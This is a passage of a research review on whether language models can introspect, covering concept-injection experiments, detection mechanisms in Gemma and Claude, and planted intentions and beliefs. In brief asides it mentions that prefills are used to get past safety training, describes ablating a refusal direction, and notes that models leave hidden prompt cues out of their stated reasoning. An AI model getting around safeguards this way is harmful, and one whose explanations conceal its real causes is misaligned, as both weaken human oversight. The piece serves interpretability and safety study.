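The models don't report an injection whenever anything in the conversation is out of place. When Lederman and Mahowald made their models reply "Bread." for no apparent reason but injected nothing, neither model ever claimed to detect an injected thought. This is compatible with the result from the instruction to be obsessed with something, because a single misplaced word is a much weaker manipulation.

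The test has not settled the question for Claude either. Singh and colleagues could not run it on the model Lindsey studied because researchers outside Anthropic cannot edit that model's activations. In Lindsey's experiment with sentences, though, Opus 4.1 kept injected content separate from text.

### What could an outsider work out?

A model can correctly report a fact about itself that anyone reading the conversation could have worked out just as easily. *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (Comșa and Shanahan, 2025) proposes a "lightweight" definition of introspection, which roughly requires that the report be accurate and that the internal state it describes helped cause it. Under this definition, a model that infers its sampling temperature from the style of its own sentence can count as introspecting.

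In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, Song, Lederman and colleagues say they think the lightweight definition is too permissive. They require the process behind the report to be more reliable than any process a third party could use with the same or less computation. In their experiments, models asked about their sampling temperature seemed to introspect by the lightweight definition but failed this stricter one.

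Singh and colleagues found the same problem in an experiment by Ji-An and colleagues, in which a model read sentences such as "I told my baby I loved her when she cried". The researchers labelled each sentence according to the model's activations, showed the model some labelled examples, and asked it to label new sentences. The model did well, but it could have learned the labels without observing its activations, because the labels largely followed from the sentences. Singh and colleagues found this by training simple probes on the numbers that represent the input words before the first layer. These probes predicted the labels as well as the model did, or better.

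They then shuffled the original labels before using them to find a direction in the activations, which broke the link between the labels and the meaning of the sentences. The model's accuracy fell almost to the level it would reach by always giving the most common answer. This shows that the model could have produced the original result without introspection. The drop is weaker evidence that models lack introspection, since an arbitrary direction may be hard to report even for a model that can report more meaningful ones. Singh and colleagues make a similar objection to studies of whether models can monitor their beliefs.

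Concept injection avoids this problem because the prompt is the same whether or not the experimenter edits the activations, so an outsider who reads only the prompt can do no better than chance. An outsider who can also see the activations can do better. Rubin and colleagues' linear probe located edits more accurately than the released OLMo base model did, and running a probe takes very little compute. A model that reports its own state correctly almost every time could therefore fail to meet Song and colleagues' definition if their third party is allowed to use such a probe, but would meet it if the third party sees only text.

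Ferrara's August 2026 study of eight open models compared each model's reports with those of a copy that saw only the visible output. A report had to do better than the copy's to count as more than text reading. The study also used random edits matched by impact, meaning that they affected later processing about as much as the concept edits did. A random vector as long as a concept vector may disrupt later layers much less. Matching only the lengths therefore makes it easy to mistake a reaction to damage for detection of a particular concept.

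The models' reports didn't even distinguish edits from shams, which is an easier comparison. Across 11,216 pairs of trials, an equivalence test limited any advantage over chance to less than 0.15 percentage points of AUROC. Such a test is more informative than a non-significant result because it shows how large an undetected effect could be. Ferrara matched random edits by impact in only one model and overshot in another, and the text-only observer was weak, but neither problem explains why the reports failed to distinguish edits from shams.

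Qwen2.5-7B gave the same answer on every trial when Ferrara asked whether anything had changed, so its AUROC was exactly 0.5. But it was less confident in that answer after an edit, and its stated confidence distinguished edits from shams with an AUROC of 0.647. This resembles the signals other researchers found in the middle layers of models that denied an injection. However, the drop in confidence could just mean that an edit makes the model less certain of whatever it says next.

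Ferrara's result is hard to reconcile with a general ability to report edits, but it doesn't contradict the results from larger models. Ferrara's models were far smaller than Lederman and Mahowald's. Some of the edits also changed only individual attention heads or other internal features, and these edits may be harder to detect than a strong concept vector.

### Does introspection require a second-order process?

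For Singh and colleagues, introspection requires a second-order computation as well as privileged access. In this computation, the model represents something about its own representations, such as "my normal state was altered" or "I got this answer by guessing". Privileged access alone is not enough, because every answer a language model gives depends on its internal states. When a model judges whether a film review is positive, for example, it uses its own representation of the review, but nobody calls this introspection.

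They compare this to reflection in programming. Every program computes with stored values, but a reflective one can also look up facts about them, such as their type, and use those facts to choose its next step. A transformer always computes with its internal states, and the question is whether it also forms descriptions of them.

A study by Binder and colleagues shows why a model could meet one of the two requirements without the other. A model finetuned to predict its own behavior did so better than a different model trained on the same behavior. The first model may have privileged access, but it could make its predictions by answering the hypothetical question internally and reporting the answer, without representing anything about how it reached that answer.

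Not everyone accepts this requirement. On one philosophical view, people have no special inner sense and learn about their own minds by the same kind of inference they use on other people. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that models could meet this standard more easily. Lederman and Mahowald are willing to call content-agnostic detection introspection. They compare it to Nisbett and Wilson's account of how people notice a change in themselves and then invent an explanation for it. The two groups therefore agree on much of the evidence but disagree about what should count as introspection.

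In an earlier version of their paper, Singh and colleagues argued that no purely behavioral test could establish second-order computation. To say that a model introspects is to make a claim about its mechanism, and a simple rule, such as one that reacts to large activations, could in principle produce the same answers as a self-monitoring process.

The same argument would apply to any claim about how a mind works. A child who gets every sum right might have memorized the answers, and teachers rule this out by setting new sums. Behavior can rule out simple rules about activations in the same way. Lindsey found that Opus 4.1 detected concept vectors at lengths where it detected no random ones. A rule based on length alone would treat both kinds of vector alike, so it can't explain these reports, but a rule that responds to concept-like directions still could.

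The August 2026 revision takes a more moderate position. It calls for experiments in which first-order and second-order explanations predict different results and, ultimately, for evidence about how the model is organised internally. According to the revision, stronger evidence would show that a state representing "my processing is abnormal" responds to many kinds of abnormality, and to the abnormality itself rather than to a cue such as unusually large activations. It would also show that the model uses this state, for example to hedge an answer when its processing has gone wrong.

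Experimenters can test much of this by editing activations and observing what the model does. They could check whether the model becomes more cautious on an unrelated question after an injection it reports, but not after one it misses. This result would not prove that the model has a second-order process, but we would not expect it if the edit simply triggered the sentence "I detect an injected thought".

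### Re-running the tests on more models

In *LLM Introspection* (December 2026), Shiller reviewed a year of research on concept injection and repeated existing experiments on a wide range of models. Shiller also examined a problem that can hide introspection. Models often deny having mental states because of how they describe themselves as AI systems, so a model may answer "no" when asked about injected thoughts, whether or not it can detect them. The rate of reports could therefore be low because of this habit or high because of a bias toward "yes".

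Shiller describes the overall results as "fairly messy" and concludes that other factors can account for much of the apparent introspection, which weakens the case for introspection. The argument depends on the assumption that we should not expect current training to produce introspection by default. Someone who thought training was likely to produce it would need stronger evidence to give up that view.

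The most plausible candidates for access to internal states are models that only their developers can edit. Shiller argues that simpler explanations account for similar behavior in open models, so researchers with special access now have to show that their models are different. The results on unrelated yes-or-no questions and the weak response to random vectors are evidence that Opus 4.1 is different. Anthropic could add to this evidence by running the three-way test on its own models and giving them mismatched clues about the injected concept.

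## What happens inside the model between edit and report?

A planted state has to pass through many layers before it can affect a report, and the report can go wrong at any of them. Lindsey finds it easy to explain how a model names an injected concept, since the vector makes the word for that concept more likely. It is harder to explain how the model notices the injection, because a concept such as dust has no connection to the answer "yes, I detect an injected thought". Lindsey suggested that models may contain an anomaly detector, which reacts when activations differ from what the context would normally produce. Researchers have since looked for such a detector in open models, where they can alter single components and see how the answer changes.

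### How Gemma detects an injection

In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar and colleagues traced how Gemma 3 27B, a 62-layer model, detects injected concepts. They injected 500 concepts at layer 37, with 100 trials for each. The model detected 38.2% of the injections on average. It detected "garlic" every time and never detected 63 of the concepts, including "silk" and "irony". It raised no false alarms when the prompt numbered the trial from 1 to 10, but "Trial 30" reliably made it falsely report apples.

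The researchers then looked for the components responsible for detection. When they replaced the output of the feed-forward block at layer 45 with its average from runs without an injection, detection fell from 39.0% to 24.2%. The same change at any other layer had a smaller effect. No single attention head (a component that copies information from one text position to another) made much difference.

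To see what the feed-forward blocks were doing, the researchers used transcoders, separately trained approximations that split a block's output into many features, each active on a recognisable kind of text. About 200 features in layers 45 to 61, which the researchers call gates, push the model toward "No". On ordinary text, the strongest gate is most active just before an emphatic "no", as in "a strict no-no". During the test, it is most active when nothing has been injected and becomes less active as the injection gets stronger. Gemma therefore answers "no" by default, and an injection has to make the gates less active before the model will answer "yes".

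Two interventions support this account. When the researchers reset the gates to their no-injection levels during injected runs, detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. When they copied the lowered levels into runs without an injection, the model claimed to detect an injection in up to 25.1% of trials.

Features in earlier layers suppress the gates. These "evidence carriers" are most common in layer 38, immediately after the injection, and each becomes more active as the activation moves in a particular direction. Some respond to a topic, such as a feature for geological terms that responds to "granite", while others respond to interjections in informal writing. No small group of them is essential. The researchers had to reset about 441,000 carriers to bring detection down from 38.6% to 13.8%.

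This mechanism is hard to explain as a general push toward "yes". Resetting the 200 features that most promote "Yes" hardly changed detection. The researchers also took pairs of concepts that Gemma usually detected and injected the difference between their vectors, once in each direction. In 23.3% of pairs, both injections triggered detection, whereas at most one could if detection depended on how far the activation moved along a single "yes" direction.

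Naming the injected concept relies mostly on components other than those used for detection. To measure naming separately, Macar and colleagues began Gemma's reply with a claim that it had detected an injection and let it supply the concept. Gemma named the right concept 57.7% of the time, and 46.2% after they reset the gates. Detection was best for injections in the middle layers, while naming in this test kept improving as injections moved toward the last layers. These results fit Lederman and Mahowald's view that models detect an anomaly without recognising its content, but detection and naming overlap. Resetting the evidence carriers lowered correct naming to 38.3%, so some features that help Gemma detect an injection also carry information about the concept.

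The gates develop during post-training. The base version of Gemma claimed to detect an injection in about 40% of trials whether or not there was one, and its gates responded much more weakly. Another model, OLMo 3.1 32B, has a released checkpoint from each stage of training. The first that could tell injected trials from controls came after direct preference optimization (DPO), which shows a model pairs of replies and teaches it to favor the better one. Training on the better replies alone did not produce the ability, and neither did DPO on pairs with randomly swapped labels. The subject of the pairs mattered little, since mathematics alone or science alone was enough. The researchers did not determine why comparing replies has this effect.

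### Making the model readier to answer "yes"

Post-training also teaches models to refuse harmful requests, and it may teach them to deny having thoughts. Macar and colleagues computed a refusal direction, the difference between Gemma's average activations on harmful and harmless instructions, and removed it from every layer. At injection strength 2, detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8% and false alarms from 0% to 7.3%. The share of injections that the model both detected and named rose from 4.6% to 24.1%. In a simpler version of the experiment on five models, removing a random direction of the same size mostly didn't help.

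These figures do not show that Gemma became better at telling edited runs from unedited ones. After the change,

d′ = z(0.638) − z(0.073) = 0.35 − (−1.45) = 1.80

The earlier d′ was 1.34 if the true false-alarm rate was one in 200, and 2.05 if it was one in 2,000. Removing the refusal direction may therefore have left the model's sensitivity about the same and only reduced the evidence it needed before answering "yes". We would expect this if the information was already present but the model's tendency to deny kept it out of the answer.

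The researchers also trained a single bias vector, which they added to the output of layer 29 on every trial. Using 400 concepts, they trained it to make the model say "Yes, I detect an injected thought" and name the concept after an injection, and deny detecting one otherwise. On 100 new concepts, the vector raised the detection rate by 74.7 percentage points and the rate of both detecting and naming the concept by 54.7, with no false alarms. Because the vector is the same on every trial, the information about which trials contain an injection must come from the model's response to the injection.

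The improvement did not extend to other self-reports. With the vector in place, Gemma recognised 16.1% of the replies that the researchers had written on its behalf, down from 36.3%. It also became less likely to mention a hint that had changed its answer to a test question. On one set of questions, the rate fell from 37.5% to 21.5%. Its replies were about half as long, perhaps because the training targets were short, confident sentences. The logit lens, which decodes activations into words, showed that the vector contained a general push toward "YES", which helps when a model mistakenly says "no" by default but does not make it better at observing itself.

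### A signal that fades before the answer

Signs of detection can also appear in the middle layers of a network and weaken before the final layers. Pearson-Vogel, Kulveit and colleagues injected concepts into layers 21 to 42 of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, a 64-layer model, while it processed the first message and a fixed reply. They stopped the injection before the question, so the model could answer only from what it had stored at those earlier positions.

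The logit lens showed no sign of detection until about layer 48. The probability of "yes" differed most between injected and ordinary runs around layers 58 to 62, where it approached 100% after an injection. The difference shrank sharply in the last two or three layers. When the prompt gave no background information, the final probability of "yes" was 0.3% after an injection and 0.2% without one, so the replies alone would have suggested that the model detected nothing.

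Adding a document to the prompt raised these figures to 39.9% and 0.8%. The document explained how a transformer can carry information forward from earlier text, and included the abstract of Lindsey's study. But in the November 2026 revision, accurate information is not necessary. The table gives balanced accuracy, the average of the model's accuracy on injected and ordinary runs, so guessing scores 50%.

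| Question | Added text | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Do you detect an injected thought? | None | 50.1% |
| Do you detect an injected thought? | Accurate document | 69.6% |
| Does some concept seem particularly salient? | None | 68% |
| Does some concept seem particularly salient? | Meaningless filler of the same length | 84% |

The document's effect also depends on the model. It lowered the accuracy of Llama 3.3 70B from 75.2% to 37.9%. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues suggest that describing changes to a model's internals may trigger a learned denial, which the vaguer question avoids. This explanation is untested, and the vaguer question may be easier. A model in which "death" is unusually active could answer that something seems salient without detecting that anyone had changed its activations.

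Control questions also limit the result. Injections hardly changed the answers to plain factual questions, but they shifted answers to confusing ones, such as whether snakes have eyelids, by up to 25.8 percentage points, compared with up to 39.1 points on the question about injected thoughts. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues observed the late drop but did not alter the late layers to see whether the answer would change, so we don't know whether anything like Gemma's gates causes the drop.

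### Whether to report, and which position

Zou and colleagues did alter the components in their September 2026 study. A model had to say which of ten labelled tokens had received an injection, or answer "none". They studied Qwen3-4B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, and worked with attention heads instead of transcoder features.

In the middle layers of each model, the researchers found groups of 32 heads that affect whether the model names a position at all. They call these "gate heads". Unlike the gates in Gemma 3 27B, these heads can promote a report as well as suppress one. One or two "router heads" in a later layer help select the position. When the researchers made the router heads attend to a different candidate, the model most often named that candidate instead.

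Another experiment gave the gate heads and router heads conflicting positions. Starting from a run with no injection, the researchers replaced the gate heads' outputs with those from an injection at one position, and the router heads' outputs with those from an injection at another. The models named the router's position in 38% to 40% of trials and the gate's position in 3% to 5%. The gate heads made a report more likely without determining which position it named. Because router outputs alone don't fully restore a report, a model can answer "none" while some of its components carry the correct location.

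The gate heads also help explain why models locate some concepts better than others. An attention head compares a query, computed at the current position, with a key at each earlier position, and copies most from the positions whose keys match best. Injecting concepts that the models located accurately changed the keys only 1.08 to 1.22 times as much as injecting other concepts did, but the changes matched the query 1.20 to 1.80 times as strongly. How easily a model can report an injection therefore depends on how well the change matches the query, as well as on the size of the injection.

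This evidence comes from favorable cases. For the main tests, Zou and colleagues kept only the 300 concepts that each model had located best in earlier trials and used one injection layer and strength per model. Even so, the models located 44% to 66% of injections on average.

### Why a successful probe is not enough

Finding information in a model's activations with a probe doesn't show that the model itself has access to it. In Rubin and colleagues' November 2026 study, a probe located almost every edit early in the training of OLMo 3 32B, while the model only guessed. But a model at that stage has seen little text and may not understand the question, so its wrong answers are weak evidence about whether it can access the information.

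In the same study, researchers detected injections in networks with random weights, even with no question in the prompt. They altered one of nine sentences, let the network process 256 more tokens, and trained a probe on an activation after those tokens. The probe chose the right sentence 21.5% of the time, compared with 10.9% when they injected nothing. To show that a model uses the information a probe can read, researchers have to change that information and see whether the model's answers change too.

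### The states Claude can put into words

Anthropic took this approach with ordinary concepts as well as injected ones in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026). The researchers used the Jacobian lens to find, for each word in the vocabulary, a direction that makes the model more likely to output that word now or later. Only about 25 of these directions are strongly active at once. The part of an activation that they make up, called the J-space, never accounts for more than a tenth of the activation's variance.

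In one experiment, the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. Just before the answer, the lens showed "Soccer". When they swapped the amounts of the "Soccer" and "Rugby" directions and left the rest of the activation unchanged, the model answered "Rugby". This result alone is unsurprising because the researchers had chosen the directions for their effect on the model's words.

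In a second experiment, the researchers made concept vectors by Lindsey's method and split each into the part inside the J-space and the remainder. The J-space part held only 6% to 7% of the vector's variance. They scaled both parts to the same size and used each to swap one item for another. The J-space part put the new item among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the remainder. When they also held the relevant J-space directions at their original values, the remainder had no effect. So the model's ability to report a concept depends on a small part of the concept's vector.

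The J-space also carries intermediate steps in unspoken reasoning. To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model has to identify a spider, though neither the prompt nor the answer contains the word. Replacing "spider" with "ant" in the J-space changed the answer from 8 to 6. Similar swaps produced the matching answer for 70% of 50 such questions. They worked only at earlier layers than swaps of the answers did, which suggests that the "ant" direction did not simply contain the answer "6".

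Some uses of a state bypass the J-space. The researchers gave the model a passage in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space. The model then answered "French" when asked for the language, and named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author in that language. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a shorter account of the same research, reports that when the researchers removed the most active J-space contents throughout a text, Claude still wrote fluently and picked facts out of passages, but its multi-step reasoning almost disappeared.

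The J-space is an approximation. The lens covers only concepts that correspond to a single token. In a test that asked for various facts about countries, months, animals and numbers, 76 of 192 swaps produced the expected answer. Swaps of numbers failed most often, either because the model handles small numbers outside the J-space or because the lens finds the wrong directions for them.

### Choosing where to plant a state

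Experimenters testing self-reports should plant the state before the layers that determine whether the model reports it. In Gemma 3 27B, that means before the gates that begin at layer 45. A vector added near the end can still make the model say the corresponding word, but the detection mechanism has little chance to respond, so correctly naming the word is weak evidence of introspection. In Claude, the layers after the first third and before the last few are the most promising place to plant a state, because the Jacobian lens gives mostly noise in the first third and the last few layers mainly represent the next word.

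Two vectors of equal length but different directions can have J-space parts of very different sizes, so matching their lengths doesn't make them equally reportable. In Ferrara's pain experiment, the edit changed what a model did but not what it reported. This could happen if the pain direction lay mostly outside the part of the activations that the model can report on. Splitting the direction in two, as Anthropic did with concept vectors, would test this.

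But planting a state only in the J-space would make the test too easy. Researchers identify those directions by their effect on words, so a matching report may only result from steering. The experimenter can reduce this risk by asking for something that follows from the state, as with the spider's legs, and by ending the edit before the question, as Pearson-Vogel and colleagues did. For a planted belief, it's also worth checking tasks the model performs automatically, because the Spanish passage shows that a model can report one thing while its writing still depends on another.

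### When a model wrongly answers "no"

A model may falsely answer "no" even when it has access to the state it was asked about. It lacks access if information about the edit never reaches the components that form its answer. If the information does reach them and the model still answers "no", the failure is in reporting.

Gemma detected injections much more often after the researchers removed its refusal direction. This is good evidence of a reporting failure, because that direction contains no information about which trials had an injection. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the researchers removed the direction from every layer, and some evidence carriers became less closely related to detection afterwards. The altered model may therefore have used signals that the original did not.

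A stricter test would leave the early and middle layers untouched and change only the late components that push the answer toward "no". If the model then answered "yes" after injections and "no" on sham runs, information about the injection must have reached those late layers in the original model. A rise in "yes" answers on both kinds of run would show only a change in bias.

Researchers could also look for the information in the model's other behavior. A model that denies an edit might still choose the right concept from a list, or become more cautious after an edit that disrupts its reasoning. Resetting the suspected signal should remove that behavior. In experiments by Pearson-Vogel and colleagues, the model could sometimes pick the right concept even when its yes-or-no answers were no better than chance, but this may show only that the injected concept persisted, not that the model detected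 the edit.

The opposite pattern would point to a failure of access. The planted state would change the model's behavior, but altering the late layers would not produce correct reports. The model would report correctly if the same content were written into the part of the activations that it can report on.

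## Do models report planted beliefs and intentions as their own?

Intentions and beliefs, unlike injected concepts, have content that can be right or wrong. A model's claim that it meant to write "bread" is accurate only if it had planned to, and a model that believes Rome is the capital of France is wrong about France. Experimenters have tried to plant both intentions and beliefs, although what they planted may be simpler than either.

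### Getting a model to claim a word it didn't choose

A user or experimenter can prefill a model's reply by writing part of it, and the model then continues as if it had written that text itself. People often use prefills to get around safety training, so Anthropic trains Claude to resist them. Lindsey used a one-word prefill to test whether Claude checks its own words against an earlier plan.

Lindsey asked Claude what word came to mind as it read a sentence, and forced its reply to be "bread". Claude accepted the word as its own once he had injected a vector for "bread" into its activations over that sentence.

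Lindsey tested 50 pairs of sentences and words at five injection strengths, and Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether each reply apologised for the word or otherwise disowned it. Adding the vector during the follow-up question instead had no similar effect. He also made two other checks:

- He injected the vector for a different, random word, in case any disturbance made the model accept the prefill.
- He asked the model to copy the sentence, to see whether the edit had overwritten its record of the text.

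Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 showed the largest drop in apologies, and many other Claude models showed a smaller one. These results use the injection layer and strength that worked best for each model, so they overstate the typical effect. In Opus 4.1, the best layer was slightly over halfway through the network. Injecting at a later layer, which worked best for noticing and naming concepts, did not reduce apologies. Success at one kind of self-report may therefore be weak evidence of success at another.

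When Claude accepted a planted word, it also invented a reason for thinking of it, much as Johansson and Hall's participants defended photographs they had not chosen. In the "bread" example, it then acknowledged that its reason was bizarre and became less committed to it. Lindsey did not count such replies as apologies.

### Was it an intention or an association?

Claude could have judged the forced word by comparing it with a stored prediction of what it was going to produce, which Lindsey calls introspection. Or it could have reread the sentence and worked out what it would have produced. Lindsey acknowledges a range of possibilities between these two.

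The edit would affect the answer whether the model used a plan or worked out its answer afresh. Once the activations over a sentence contain "bread", bread becomes a reasonable word to associate with that sentence, so a model working out its answer afresh would accept it too. Injecting the vector during the follow-up question can't separate the two explanations, because it leaves the sentence's activations unchanged.

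Lindsey's vectors may include a plan to say "bread", because he recorded them just before the model replied to "Tell me about bread". But the experiment shows only that the planted state made the word seem to fit. Editing only the position immediately before the forced word, where the model settles on its answer, would be a better test of intention because it would leave the model's representation of the sentence unchanged.

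In *From Simulation to Enaction*, G. and Lindsey (2026) changed a model's apparent intention without adding a vector. They gave Llama 3.1 70B open-ended prompts, such as "Think of a food and explain why you find it interesting", and matching specific prompts, such as a request to describe haggis. The model answered and then reported whether someone had prefilled the start of its answer.

While a model reads, it stores a key and a value at each position, which attention heads use later to find and copy information. G. and Lindsey waited until the answer was complete, then replaced the keys and values stored for the open prompt with those from the specific one. The answer itself did not change, but the model's verdict often did:

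- When the model had chosen its own topic, the swap could make it report a prefill that had never happened. This worked in all eight subject areas for at least one choice of when to begin the swap.
- When the researchers had prefilled the answer with "Haggis is", the swap made the model stop reporting the prefill. In five subject areas, the probability of the verdict "prefilled" was 0.56 to 0.99 before the swap. Afterwards it was below 0.01 in four of them and 0.16 in the fifth.

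The verdict did not depend on how surprising the text was to the model. Applying only the part of the swap along directions that track surprise did not change the verdict, and applying the rest reproduced the full effect.

This shows that the model compares its answer with something stored at the prompt, but that may not be an intention. The specific prompt names haggis, so the swap also changes the model's record of what the user asked for. After a request for haggis, an answer about pizza looks out of place and an answer about haggis looks normal, whatever the model had planned. The researchers could avoid this problem by swapping between two prompts that name no topic but lead the model to choose different topics.

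Models can also disown text because of how it is written. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) found that Claude Opus 4.5 detected 9% to 35% of prefills that contradicted its preferences, and that detection depended mainly on mismatched style.

### Measuring which answer dominates

For beliefs, the experimenter needs to know which answer the model favours internally. Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues (2026) propose a measure called Belief Dominance in *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*. They count as a belief any concept that emerges in the activations in response to a prompt, and measure how easily the model can put it into words.

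Suppose a prompt states that the capital of France is Rome and then asks for the capital of France. The model reasons in writing before giving its final answer. For each token of this reasoning, at each of several layers, the researchers:

1. Save the activation h.
2. Run the model separately on "Sure, I'll tell you about x", with h in place of the activation for "x".
3. Let the model continue, and check whether the text mentions Paris or Rome.

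They repeat the last two steps with h inserted at different layers. The score ψ(h, b) is 1 if any of the resulting texts mentions answer b, and 0 otherwise. Belief Dominance is the average score over all n tokens of the reasoning and all L layers:

BD(b) = (1 / nL) × Σ ψ(h, b)

If the reasoning had five tokens and the researchers used four layers, they would save 20 activations. Suppose six of these produced a mention of Paris and 11 produced a mention of Rome:

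BD(Paris) = 6/20 = 0.30

BD(Rome) = 11/20 = 0.55

BD(Paris) − BD(Rome) = −0.25

The negative difference means Rome dominates. The researchers used about a quarter of each model's layers and left out tokens that produced neither answer.

They tested Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B on questions that each model could answer correctly without a misleading prompt. The median differences between the true and false answers were:

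| Prompt | Gemma | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Question only | 0.45 | 0.61 |
| Mentions the false answer in a neutral sentence | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| States the false answer as fact | −0.35 | 0.21 |
| States it and tells the model to trust the user | −0.49 | 0.12 |

Stating the false answer had a much larger effect than mentioning it, so Belief Dominance does more than detect that a word has appeared. But it doesn't show whether the model accepts the claim. "The capital is Rome" and "the user wrongly says Rome" could both make Rome easy to decode. Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues average over all of the reasoning to reduce the effect of passing mentions, but a model that argues against Rome at length would still score highly for it. The false answer was also most dominant when the model was instructed to trust the user, and a model can follow that instruction without believing the user. Belief Dominance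 is therefore closer to a measure of how active an answer is than to a test of belief depth like those Slocum and colleagues used.

### Steering toward the other answer

Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues then tested whether dominance affects the answer. If a model had chosen Paris, they looked in the first half of its reasoning for an activation h′ that produced Rome, at a token where no layer produced Paris. They restarted the reasoning from there and added h′ at every tenth token, stopping before the final answer. After each addition, they rescaled the activation to its original length:

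h ← (h + 2h′) × ‖h‖ / ‖h + 2h′‖

Pushing a model toward a given answer worked in 66.7% to 85.4% of cases, depending on the model, the direction of the push, and whether the task was a factual question or a puzzle about which person or thing a pronoun refers to. On factual questions, Gemma had both the highest rate, when pushed toward the false answer, and the lowest, when pushed toward the true one.

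The researchers compared the scores the model gave to the two possible answers just before it responded, and counted any shift in the intended direction as a success. An edit meant to favor Rome would succeed if it reduced Paris's lead from 5.0 points to 4.9, even though the model would still answer Paris. Chance is 50%, because a meaningless edit would succeed about half the time. The results show that the activations influence the answer, but an ordinary steering vector for Rome would probably influence it too.

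### Asking models to predict their own activations

To test whether models can report Belief Dominance, the researchers used a method from Ji-An and colleagues, in which a model learns from labelled examples to label sentences by its own activations. Ji-An and colleagues adapted the method from neurofeedback, in which people watch a live reading of their brain activity and learn to control it. The model instead gets the readings in its prompt.

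Researchers scored each sentence along one direction in the model's activations, as a linear probe does, and divided the scores into two groups. They gave the model a label for each group but did not explain what the labels meant.

In one version, the direction came from a probe Ji-An and colleagues trained to detect descriptions of unethical acts. In the other, it was a principal component, a direction along which the activations varied a lot.

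Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues replaced these labels with three levels of Belief Dominance: low, middle and high. They showed the model 30 labelled questions, ten for each level, and told it that the label was a score for the activation of its "brain". On factual questions, Gemma correctly predicted the level 48% of the time for the true answer and 42% for the false answer. Llama's accuracy was 46% and 54%, respectively, compared with 33% for guessing. On the pronoun task, Gemma's accuracy was 39% to 43%, while Llama's did not differ significantly from chance.

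Even a perfect score would not show that a model was observing a current belief. The researchers had measured dominance while the model reasoned to an answer, but in this test it gave only a label, so it had to predict the outcome of reasoning it had not carried out. A model could do this from general knowledge about which facts it tends to hold on to.

### Predicting the labels from names alone

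Singh and colleagues tested these predictions with the same kind of input-only classifier that they had used on Ji-An and colleagues' sentences. They gave each classifier only two names from each question. One classifier received the subject and the false answer ("France" and "Rome"), and the other received the true and false answers ("Paris" and "Rome"). Neither received the rest of the prompt, so nothing in their input indicated that the prompt contained a false claim.

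On a test set with equal numbers of low, middle and high labels, the results were:

| Model | Dominance predicted for | Model's own prediction | Classifier with "France" and "Rome" | Classifier with "Paris" and "Rome" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | True answer | 47% | 49% | 50% |
| Llama | False answer | 39% | 51% | 54% |
| Gemma | True answer | 45% | 53% | 52% |
| Gemma | False answer | 41% | 50% | 48% |

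The classifiers also did at least as well on the original, unbalanced questions. Llama scored at most 54% on these, below the 57% it would have got by always giving the most common label. However, its balanced examples did not reveal which label that was. Singh and colleagues suggest that the names predict dominance because they indicate how often each one appears in training data. A fact about a famous place may be more firmly fixed in a model than a fact about an obscure one.

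The comparison favours the classifiers in two ways. They trained on 450 examples, while the language models saw 30. The 900 examples seem to consist of 300 questions, each in three versions with the same names. If Singh and colleagues split these at random without keeping versions together, about three-quarters of the test examples would have had another version in the training set. A classifier could then have done well partly by remembering pairs of names. A fairer comparison would train the classifiers on the same 30 examples as the language models and test them on new names.

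But the models' modest scores still aren't good evidence of introspection, because the names alone carry much of the information.

Singh and colleagues used their stricter control, shuffling the labels, only on Ji-An and colleagues' ethics sentences. Accuracy collapsed there, but that doesn't show it would fall as far on Belief Dominance.

### Does an edit change the prediction?

Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues also edited the model while it predicted its own dominance. They left the question unchanged and injected an activation that encoded the false answer. If the model relied only on the words of the question, the injection would not change its predictions.

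On factual questions, the share of cases in which Gemma predicted high dominance rose from 17% to 47% for the false answer and fell from 35% to 23% for the true answer. Llama's share rose from 7% to 24% for the false answer and fell from 36% to 5% for the true answer. On the pronoun task, Gemma's predictions changed less consistently and Llama's did not change.

This is the strongest evidence in the study because the names were the same with and without the edit. A classifier that saw only the names would have given the same label both times. The models' predictions therefore depend on their internal states, which meets Lindsey's grounding condition.

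Singh and colleagues reply that the model may calculate its label directly from its representations of the two answers. Injecting more "Rome" would then change the calculation without the model representing its own belief. The result fits this explanation and introspection equally well. Injecting an unrelated city, such as Madrid, would help show how specific the effect is. If Madrid also raised the predicted dominance of Rome, the model would be responding to the injection itself or to cities in general. If only Rome did so, the prediction would depend on Rome specifically, but the model might still be reporting how active the word is instead of what it believes.

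### Planting a complete belief

Very few experiments have planted a complete factual belief by editing activations and then asked the model about it. Lindsey injected words and suggested that future experiments could use representations of whole statements. Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues injected a possible answer and asked for a number. Slocum and colleagues planted complete claims, but they did so by changing the weights rather than editing activations. Their models mostly kept to the claims even when told that training had taught them something false.

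Beliefs also pose a problem that injected words do not, because a model can answer "Do you believe that Rome is the capital of France?" just by considering what the capital of France is. Philosophers call this kind of self-knowledge transparent, because the speaker answers by considering the world instead of their own mind. Any edit that makes the model name Rome as the capital will probably also make it say that it believes Rome is the capital. That report would be accurate and would depend on the planted state, but we couldn't infer from it whether the model can observe its own beliefs.

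Experimenters therefore need a question that the model can't answer using only its beliefs about France. They could present ten facts, change the model's belief about one of them, and ask which belief had changed. The planted belief would have to be as plausible as the one it replaced, or the model could use its knowledge that Rome is in Italy to identify the change. The birthplaces of ten obscure people would work better than ten capital cities.

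## Do a model's explanations name the planted cause?

When a model explains why it gave an answer, usually nobody knows the true reason, so nobody can check the explanation. If the experimenter has planted a cause and confirmed that it changes the answer, a correct explanation must name that cause. Explaining an answer this way is more demanding than naming an injected concept, because the model must also connect the influence to something it did.

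### Cues hidden in the prompt

Researchers first planted causes in plain text. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues gave models multiple-choice examples in which the correct answer always came first. The models then tended to choose the first answer on new questions, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recounts. According to *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026), the models did not mention such cues in their written reasoning.

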